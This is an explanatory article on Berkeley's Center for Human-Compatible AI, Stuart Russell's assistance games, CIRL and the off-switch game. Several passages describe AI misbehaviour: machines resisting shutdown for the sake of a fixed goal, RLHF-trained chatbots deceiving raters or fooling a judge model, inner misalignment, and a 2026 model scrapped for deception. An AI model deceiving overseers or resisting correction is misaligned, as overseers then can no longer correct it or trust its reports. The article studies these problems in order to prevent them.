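# The Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 to 2021: assistance games and growth

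## What did Stuart Russell think was wrong with AI, and what was the center meant to do about it?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, where researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence useful to people, and under their control, as it becomes more capable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell launched it in 2016 around the idea that designers, who usually give a machine a fixed goal, should instead build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from them.

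CHAI dates its launch to 29 August 2016. Russell was by then a senior mainstream computer scientist, best known for co-writing *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the field's most widely used textbooks. His standing mattered to the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the money, about $5.6 million over five years. Its staff wrote that he seemed more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would make AI safety a more ordinary subject for machine learning researchers.

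Seven professors joined Russell as co-investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy listed some topics they might take up. A fairly concrete one was using several kinds of source, such as text and video, to learn what people value. The others were more unusual for a computer science department. One was how a machine should handle a goal containing words like "health" or "death", which nobody can define completely. Another was what structure human values have, given that people are inconsistent and can only calculate so much. A third was what an ideal system of values would look like, including how it would trade one person's interests against another's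 and whether it would stay stable over the long term.

Russell told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had funded some of his earlier work, that the research was "obviously in the very early stages" (Conn, 2016, *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*). He hoped to find good PhD students and postdocs and start training them.

### Reward functions, and how to infer them

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, and a learning machine tries to make that number as large as possible. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the rule might be one point for every gram of dust it picks up, minus fifty for every vase it breaks. Somebody has to write the rule, and anything that person leaves out has no effect on the number.

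In reinforcement learning, the machine learns by trial and error how to score well. The vacuum cleaner tries different routes around the living room and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn more points. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the machine observes what somebody does and works out what reward function that person is pursuing. Russell proposed the method in 1998 and developed it with the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

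IRL is hard because a single demonstration can fit more than one rule. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), a two-armed robot at the University of Texas at Austin watched a person put a fork to the left of a plate. That fits at least two rules, since forks might go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table. The robot needed a few more demonstrations to settle on the pattern. Until then, IRL should output a set of candidate rules with a probability for each, and the center's work came to focus mainly on that kind of uncertainty.

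In 2014, Russell was on sabbatical in Paris, riding the metro to a choir rehearsal and learning his part in Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI was to improve "the aggregate quality of human experience". He did not yet know how a machine could tell what would improve it. A few months later, at a meeting on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, he discussed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and realized that a machine unsure of what people prefer could use something like IRL to find out.

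### The standard model and King Midas

Russell made his case most fully in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and has restated it in essays since. He criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. On this view, the more likely a machine's choices are to achieve the goal people gave it, the more intelligent it is. The model extends well beyond reinforcement learning. A route planner, for example, looks for the best path to a destination. Outside AI, control engineers minimise cost functions, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise welfare or profit.

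Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, acknowledged the standard model's achievements but called it "a mistake". He argued that AI researchers had taken a definition of intelligence that suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, and applied it to machines. Machines have no such entitlement, so what matters is whether their actions serve the objectives of the people around them, which those people usually cannot write down.

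The rules of chess and Go define winning, but the objective for a self-driving car is harder to define. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that most people, if asked what they want from an autonomous car, would answer "collision avoidance". A car that is too cautious about collisions drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag in the wind.

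Russell calls this the King Midas problem. Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. The damage from a badly chosen objective grows with the machine's competence. Almost any fixed objective gives a capable machine a reason to gather resources and prevent interference, since it can't finish the job if somebody stops it. Rohin Shah, who was a graduate student at the center, quotes what may be Russell's most famous line on the subject in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, Human Compatible*, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument assumes only that the machine is very competent and that a person left something out of its instructions, not that the machine is conscious or malicious.

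Russell's example of a case that had already happened was social media. Recommendation algorithms typically maximise clicks or a similar measure. They can do this by showing people what they like, but also by making people's tastes more extreme, and therefore more predictable and easier to serve. The example illustrates the mechanism well but is weaker evidence of harm. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation, and his source for the mechanism was a magazine article he had co-written.

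Russell wanted to change what AI researchers were building. He did not conclude that they should stop, largely because he thought they wouldn't. If general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to the living standard of the 88th percentile in the United States, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, and Russell puts the present value of the extra income at $13.5 quadrillion. Because the potential gain was so large, the momentum behind AI looked unstoppable to him.

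### Three principles and a proof

Russell proposed replacing the standard model with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about in how the future goes. He uses "behaviour" almost as broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, failures to act, and even the objects and institutions that people have made. The machine has no interests of its own that could compete with the person's preferences. Russell contrasts it with an employee, who needs some incentive from the employer to do what benefits the firm.

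Russell's proposal depends mainly on the machine being uncertain about its objective. One objection is that the machine can average over the possible objectives and pursue the average, which is itself a fixed objective. Russell accepts this for cases where the machine can learn nothing more. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a 60% chance to its owner wanting curry and a 40% chance to soup, and the right dinner is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Curry has an expected value of 6 and soup of 4. If the robot can't find out more, it cooks curry, just as it would if its designer had fixed the values at 6 and 4.

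If the robot can ask, and loses one point for bothering the person, it can expect 9 points, because it will always cook the right dinner. A robot with the values fixed at 6 and 4 has no reason to ask, since no answer could change its score. So the two designs differ in whether the machine keeps getting information about the person's preferences while it runs. Russell expects that this will lead the machine to ask, wait and accept correction without anyone programming in those behaviors as separate rules. In 2016 he and his colleagues at Berkeley turned the principles into a formal model, the assistance game, in which human and machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it at the start.

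Russell calls the goal AI that is "provably beneficial", which is a weaker guarantee than it may sound. The central theorem is that a person can expect to be no worse off with a robot that solves an assistance game than without it. The theorem also depends on assumptions about the robot's prior, the probabilities it gives to each possible human reward function before it has seen any evidence. The prior must not be biased too far in the wrong direction, and it must give the person's real reward function a probability above zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero.

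Other results in the same framework concern how a machine behaves before it has learned what people want. It will generally leave alone features of the world whose value it doesn't know, so a household robot might not tidy the papers on a desk. Even if it knows nothing about a person's preferences, it can help by expanding the range of things that person can do. It also has reason to let people switch it off, as long as it is uncertain about what they want.

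All of this describes an idealised machine that solves its game correctly and has a sound model of how behaviour reflects preferences. Shah thought such a model "extremely hard to get completely right". He thought people might deal with this by shutting down an uncertain machine and correcting its mistakes as they appeared, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be enough.

The principles gave the center a programme of work. Russell wanted researchers to rebuild each area of AI (search, game playing, planning, reinforcement learning) without the assumption of a known objective. In each area they would have to decide how to represent the machine's initial uncertainty and how it would get information about preferences. He was optimistic that industry would follow, since people would pay for machines that learn their preferences well, such as an assistant that knows when its owner likes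 to have meetings and can schedule them unaided.

### People who disagree, make mistakes and change

The basic version of the theory assumes one person with settled wishes. Russell spends part of the book on cases where there are several people or their wishes are unsettled, and he leaves much about these cases open.

If everyone owns a machine that serves only its owner, people who care least about others have an advantage, because their machines can consider plans that a kinder person's machine would reject. For example, if Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her machine might arrange for Ivan to be even later. Russell thinks laws against this would probably fail, because a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. A machine that weighs everyone's welfare equally has a different defect, which he calls the Somalia problem. It would leave for Somalia to help people in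 greater need, so nobody would buy one. Shah was less worried about loopholes, because people already penalise each other for breaking norms, and that system might scale up if everyone had a superintelligent machine.

A related complaint is that humans have no single set of values for a machine to serve. In an exchange printed in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell agreed that values are plural but thought the difficulty "far from impossible to handle". He added that a machine could get most moral dilemmas wrong without catastrophe, and that the survival of humanity is not a dilemma. This is a fair reply if the aim is to avoid disaster, but it helps less with the Somalia problem, in which nobody would buy the well-behaved machine. He had even less to offer on people with harmful preferences. In 2020 he told Quanta Magazine he had a gut feeling that programmers could give such preferences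 less weight.

Even one person's preferences are hard to infer from behavior. Someone who loses a chess game has made a losing move, and a machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this error, the machine needs a model of how people actually think, including the limits on how far ahead they can look. People's actions are also steps in larger plans. A man typing a sentence may be working on a paragraph of an essay for his job, and a machine could learn very little from the keystrokes alone about what he wants from life. The machine also can't take requests at face value. Someone who asks for a coffee probably believes that there is a reasonably priced one nearby, and if there isn't, the machine should check back before it walks a hundred miles to get one.

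Preferences also change over time, and Russell asks whether a machine should serve the ones a person has in 2022 or the different ones they will have in 2035. Worse, the machine might gradually mould people into wanting things that are easier to provide. Russell criticized recommendation algorithms for this, and it can happen under his own principles too, because a machine whose objective is to satisfy preferences can do so by altering either the world or the preferences. He suggests that machines should also learn "meta-preferences", meaning people's views on which ways of changing their minds are acceptable. This is only a sketch of a solution, and the machine would have to infer meta-preferences from behaviour as well, with all the same difficulties.

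### The critics

The book mattered to some readers partly because Russell had written it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated it as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Russell's team had greatly clarified what researchers were aiming for. Other reviewers, including David Leslie in *Nature*, were less persuaded.

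The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) disputed Russell's premise in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, an article for *The New York Times*. In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent climate control system tasked with restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought such a machine was incoherent. She argued that human intelligence is strongly integrated, and that its emotions, biases and sense of self may be part of what makes it general. A machine with general intelligence would therefore also have the common sense and social judgement to see that its owners didn't mean for it to kill everyone. Its goals would develop as it became part of human society, and nobody would "insert" them. She wrote of her main claim, "I can't prove it", and expected such machines to take many decades, if not centuries,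 to develop.

Russell had already answered a related objection, that superhuman AI is impossible or too distant to worry about. In an extract from the book, published by IEEE Spectrum as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he was unwilling to risk the future by "betting against human ingenuity". He had made the same point in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

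That answers Mitchell's point about timescale but not her argument about common sense. Russell's 2022 essay comes closer to answering that argument, though he wasn't writing about her. He observed that machines can have one ability without another. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. If so, a machine could far exceed people in many areas without having every human ability. Mitchell and Russell agree more than the tone of her article suggests. Both doubt that anyone can write the right goals into a machine in advance, and both expect a good machine to learn them from people. She thinks this comes with general intelligence, while he thinks that designers have to build for it and that a machine can be very capable without it.

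Shah agreed with much of the book but disagreed about how general-purpose AI might be built. Russell expected it to need several conceptual breakthroughs, in areas such as common sense and the cumulative use of knowledge. Shah thought that learning alone might produce it, and the large neural networks that companies sell in 2026 look more like his picture than Russell's. Russell's principles would be only part of the remedy for such systems, because a network trained on the right objective may still end up pursuing a different one. Researchers call this failure inner misalignment, and the principles don't address it.

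TurnTrout, the pen name of the researcher Alex Turner, later took this further in a note on his post about the book. He had written the post as though a reward function specifies a machine's goal, which he came to see as a serious misconception. In his later view, reward is a signal that reshapes the network during training, and the machine need not end up pursuing it. If he is right, many modern systems are poorly described as relentlessly maximising the objective they were given. They could still be dangerous, but people would have to look for the danger in what training produced as well as in what the designer wrote down.

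### Russell in 2026

In early October 2026, the technology news site The Information published an interview with Russell titled *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said. The episode also bears on his disagreement with Mitchell, because the model was capable enough to sell but still behaved badly.

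InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a fuller Ukrainian report on the interview, suggests that Russell had not retreated from the book, although the headline reads as if he had. He called perfect alignment unattainable, meaning a machine that knows exactly what people want and helps them get it. He said that he had first used the term "alignment" in this sense in 2014 and now regretted it, because it leads people to think that such a machine is the only way to solve the problem. He also objected to treating alignment as something developers do once, before leaving the system to run by itself. He again discussed the standard model and King Midas. All of this fits the principles of 2019, under which the machine starts out uncertain and keeps learning from people as it runs.

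Russell came to put more emphasis on regulation. In 2022 he expected economic incentives to favour rigorous standards early on, since one company's failure could damage a whole industry. By October 2026, according to InternetUA, he wanted governments to certify every model before it goes on the market, much as they require long testing and a safety certificate before an airliner carries passengers. He criticised a proposal from the leadership of the AI company Anthropic to slow development, and called for compulsory certification instead.

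## What is an assistance game, and what did the 2016 paper prove?

In June 2016, about two months before the center opened, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the assistance game. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a PhD student at Berkeley, advised by his co-authors Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" began with two problems in ordinary IRL. A robot that watches someone in the morning will infer that she wants coffee, and if it adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by giving the robot the aim of maximising her reward, whatever that turns out to be. The harder problem is that IRL treats the person as if she were alone, doing the task efficiently while the robot watches. Someone who wanted a robot to learn to make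 coffee would instead explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what one of the buttons does. So the model had to let both of them act, and let the human choose her behaviour with the robot in mind.

The paper calls this model cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, that he thought of CIRL as the simplest case of an assistance game. Other assistance games can have several people, or goals that change.

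### The parts of the game

The paper's example is a game in which a human and a robot can both make paperclips and staples, and the robot doesn't know how much the human values each.

| Part | What it is | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the world can be in | How many clips and staples the human owns, and whose turn it is |
| Human's actions | What she can do | Make 2 clips, 2 staples or 1 of each |
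| Robot's actions | What it can do | Make 90 clips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The new items join the stock |
| Hidden parameter θ | What the human wants; it stays fixed, and only she sees it | The worth of a clip, from 0 to 1; a staple is worth 1 − θ |
| Reward | A number that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and counts for both players | The worth of the items made |
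| Prior | The probabilities of each starting state and each θ, known to both players | θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Discount | A factor from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | Set to 1, so the robot's items count in full |

At the start, θ is drawn at random from the prior, and only the human sees it. At every step, both players see the state and each other's actions. They share a reward, but the robot can't see it, so it has to work out θ from the human's actions. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but both have a reason to, because the reward tends to be higher when the robot knows more about θ.

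### Turning two players into one

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The two players' best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Finding that pair is extremely hard for teams in general, because each member may have seen things the other hasn't, and a plan has to cover every combination of what they might have seen.

The paper's first main result is that a CIRL game can be converted into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem with a single decision maker. The decision maker acts without seeing the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. A doctor choosing tests for a patient with an unknown illness is in roughly this position.

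The conversion uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that specifies her action for every value of θ, such as "make clips if θ is above 0.5 and staples otherwise". She follows the rule, and the coordinator updates its probabilities for θ after seeing what she did. This works because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. The number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ, however long the game has been running. It also follows that the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ to act optimally, not the history of the game.

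Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can program a human to follow her half of such a plan. The converted problem also still took a lot of computation to solve, because the coordinator has to choose among rules for the human, and there are far more rules than actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen where the robot doesn't know which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients, she has three actions: add either one or do nothing. A rule picks an action for each possible recipe, so she has 3² = 9 possible rules with two recipes and 3⁶ = 729 with six.

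Their faster method plans backwards from the end of the game instead of searching through the rules, so at each step the program already has the robot's reply to anything the human might do. Since the human knows what she wants, the program can calculate her best action directly and discard the others. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second. One of the problems they solved had about 10 billion states, but they still considered the real world far out of reach.

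### Why the human should teach

Most IRL methods assume that the human acts as an expert working alone. The paper's other main result is a proof that she can teach the robot better by choosing actions partly for what they reveal, even when the robot expects an expert.

In the paperclip game, the human acts once, the robot acts once, and the game ends, so the robot has no more chances to learn by the time it acts. The paper showed that the robot should then act as if θ equaled its average under the robot's current probabilities, much like the kitchen robot that can't ask whether its owner wants curry or soup.

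If the human ignores the robot, she makes 2 clips when θ is above 0.5 and 2 staples when it is below. A robot that expects this and sees 2 clips can conclude only that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. On that estimate, 90 clips are worth 67.5, while 50 clips and 50 staples are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 clips.

If θ is 0.52, making 2 clips is the wrong choice. Her 2 clips are worth 1.04 and the robot's 90 are worth 46.8, for a total of 47.84. If she makes 1 of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, and the total is 1 + 50 = 51. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

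Her 2 clips and the robot's 90 are together worth 92θ, so making 1 of each as a signal is better whenever 92θ is less than 51, or θ is below about 0.554. The same reasoning for staples gives a lower limit of about 0.446. Someone acting alone would make 1 of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot's replies stay the same if it knows that she signals like this, because the average θ is still 0.5 when she makes 1 of each and is now about 0.78 when she makes 2 clips.

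The theorem shows only that such games exist. In this one, signalling raises the expected total over all values of θ from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because signalling helps only when the human is nearly indifferent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a larger problem, with a simulated robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. In the first half of each run, the human steered while the robot observed. The robot then started from a random position and had to collect as much reward as it could, using a standard IRL method to estimate what the human valued. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map. For each number of features, the researchers drew 500 random reward settings and tested two simulated humans on each. One acted as an expert, and the other balanced the reward along her path against how well the path would teach the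 robot what she valued.

The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. On a map with two good areas, the teacher visited both. Teaching did better on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true θ, and the differences were statistically significant (F > 962, p < 0.0001). On the other two measures, which compared the robot's inferred reward with the true one, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because 3 are easier to teach.

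The result also depended on how competent the robot expected the human to be, and the robot did best when it expected her to be good but fallible. If it expected her to act randomly, it learned nothing from watching her. If it expected her to act perfectly, many values of θ predicted the same path, so she had no way to show which one was hers.

### People who don't play the optimal strategy

Both humans in the grid experiment were computer programs, so the experiment leaves open the important question of whether real people would teach this way.

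In one cooking task that Malik and colleagues studied, the human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. In the optimal joint solution, the human then adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing for a turn if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot rule out soup. Pairs using the optimal solution always made the right dish, while pairs using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

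The researchers then paired the robot with simulated people who behaved in different ways. With people who taught, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when the people made mistakes. With people who acted as if they were alone, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if they also made mistakes. Much of the benefit therefore depended on how the human behaved, which designers don't control. A pilot study, which the researchers called very preliminary, gave some encouraging signs that real people teach robots they are working with.

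Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argued that a robot should expect teaching even if that assumption is sometimes wrong. In their example, a human wants one of two block shapes. For the first, the next block has to go at the side. The second needs a block at the side and a block on top, in either order. Suppose she wants the first shape, but a robot using ordinary IRL starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the second. She puts a block at the side. That fits both shapes, so it doesn't shift the robot's estimate far enough. The robot finishes the wrong shape, and nothing she can do will prevent it. A block on top would fit only the second shape, so a robot that expects teaching reasons that she would have put it there if she wanted that shape. It concludes from a block at the side that she wants the first.

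They showed that a robot can quickly calculate an exactly optimal strategy for a class of games like this one, where a single action can fully reveal what the human wants. Assistance games in general remain intractable. They argue persuasively for giving the human more influence, but a robot that treats every action as a lesson may still misread someone who wasn't trying to teach.

The 2016 game also assumes that the human knows θ, but people often have to find out what they like by trying it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot helping someone who is still learning her own preferences. This makes the robot's problem much bigger, because it has to keep track of what she might believe about her tastes as well as what those tastes might be.

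### Several people at once

With more than one person, the game is no longer fully cooperative. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that tries to maximise some combination of everyone's rewards, such as the sum, while each person cares about her own, which gives people a reason to mislead the robot. In one experiment, two simulated people each showed the robot a route across a small grid, and the robot used both to decide what to do. A person did best by demonstrating the route she really preferred when the two had similar tastes, but could do better by demonstrating a different one when their tastes conflicted.

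A theorem from voting theory by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what a designer can do about this. Suppose the demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, and the designer wants everyone to have a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Then the only schemes that work without using chance are those in which one person decides or the robot can choose between only two outcomes.

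The robot can also choose badly when people are honest. Two people might slightly prefer restaurant A to restaurant B while a third strongly prefers B. If each demonstrates her favourite, the robot sees two votes for A and one for B, though B may be better for the group. Fickinger and colleagues proved that in some cases like this the loss keeps growing for as long as the robot acts. Their partial remedy for dishonesty was to give demonstrations real consequences, so that anyone who misrepresents her preferences has to live with the result. After enough rounds, pretending stops being worthwhile. They tested these ideas only in simple settings and left the general problem open.

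### How this differs from training on human feedback

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to score well on that function. RLHF separates learning what people want from acting on it. In an assistance game, the robot does both at once, and it chooses actions partly for what it will learn from the human's response.

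In *AssistanceZero*, a Berkeley paper co-written by Russell and Dragan, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) listed problems with RLHF that they hoped assistance games would solve. People who rate answers can be fooled, so RLHF can reward a chatbot for deceiving them. It also usually rewards one answer at a time, which gives the chatbot little reason to ask a question whose benefit comes later. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, whatever rating they give, and it can be worth using a turn to ask a good question. Rohin Shah and colleagues had made a similar case in 2020. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, credit them with showing that such an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than conventional reward learning.

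Assistance games have a clear advantage over RLHF in theory, but in practice training still requires a source of the true reward. To apply the idea to chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues proposed having one language model simulate a person with a particular task while a second, which can see the task description, judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score. But it could get a high score by fooling the judge, so the method protects against deception only when the judge can detect it.

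### From a few goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

In 2021 Hadfield-Menell saw assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis. He told Filan that building existing systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much to reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty about goals weren't good enough. Listing the possible goals was hard too. *AvE* (2020) proposed that when the list is long or wrong, a robot may do better by simply increasing what the person can do.

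In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the video game Minecraft, a player builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. Each correct change to the building earns the player and the assistant a point each, and each incorrect change loses them a point.

A standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next move. A separate search procedure, adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero, uses those predictions to choose what to do. The researchers trained AssistanceZero with a simulated player, which they built from 18 recorded sessions with five people.

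The simulated player needed 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about 26% of the house. With an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, the player needed 241. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The players were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it lowered the rest of the walls.

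This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals, but it doesn't show that they beat RLHF, because the imitator had been through only the equivalent of the first stage of chatbot training. The researchers didn't run full RLHF, partly because it is hard for a rater to judge whether a single step left or right was helpful.

Lawrence Chan, who had begun the 2019 bandit paper as an intern at the center, wrote in *Post mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) that assistance games had never gained much traction. By 2022 the default was the cruder method of fitting a reward model to people's preferences and training against it. Chan thought that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory either.

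Two papers from later in 2026 give some reason to doubt him on both counts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the framework to language models without retraining them. Its program has a model write down several guesses at what the user wants, with a weight for each. The program then simulates asking a question, getting an answer and acting on it, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and asked for less clarification the longer they reasoned. When users could easily correct a mistake, the program often acted first and waited for the correction.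 Another language model simulated the users, so how well the program works with people is still unknown.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, again including Russell, made the theoretical advance. They studied a version in which the two players meet many times and the human may want something different each time, and they gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for such games. Over time, the players earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a learning algorithm of her own, but nobody can program her half of the plan, which was also the difficulty with the 2016 coordinator.

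## When would a machine let itself be switched off?

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in check by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable machine with a fixed goal would have a reason to stop them, because it couldn't achieve the goal once it was off. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch the coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

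Corrigibility is a machine's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues looked for a way to add this property to a machine that already had a goal. At best, they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, posted in November 2016 and published in 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues tried to give a machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone. Their model is an assistance game reduced to a single decision.

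### The game and the theorem

The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action would harm her. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It can act at once, perhaps after disabling the switch, and the result is worth U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

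A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. On average, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. If the robot decides alone, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0), because it has to choose between acting and switching off before it knows U. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or less than 0 either:

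E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

So the robot never loses by deferring to her, and it strictly gains if it is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

Russell's *Human Compatible* gives a numerical example, which the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) discusses in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, and thinks that U, the booking's value to her, is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. There is a 60% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she wouldn't, with an average of −20. Booking is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 more than booking, because she turns down the bookings that would lose an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

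The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If U is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5, so the assistant still asks, but gains only half a point. The model also assumes that asking carries no penalty, which Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 to be necessary for the main results. With a penalty of one point per question, the first assistant would still ask, but the second would book the hotel without asking.

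The human's decision also has to depend on U, the value of the action. If the robot assumed that the human would press the off switch with a fixed probability regardless of U, it would learn nothing from the human's decision and would have no reason to wait for it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability p, whether the hotel is good or bad. In the first example, waiting is then worth 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p, which is more than the 10 expected from booking immediately only while p is below about 31%. For the more confident assistant, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41p, so it books the hotel without waiting once p exceeds about 1.2%. If the assistant is certain that U is 10, waiting is worth 10(1 − p), so any chance of human error makes it act alone.

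Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people are more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from waiting is then

σ² × (how strongly her choice responds to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and the human has better judgement. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The second term is larger in their example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can be nearly certain about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

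In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but worse at picking an action to propose, and this drawback grew when it had more actions to choose from.

### Should a robot follow orders?

The off-switch game has one decision, but a household robot would get orders every day and could learn from them which ones to question. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that always obeys with one that uses each order to update its estimate of what the human wants, then does whatever looks best on that estimate.

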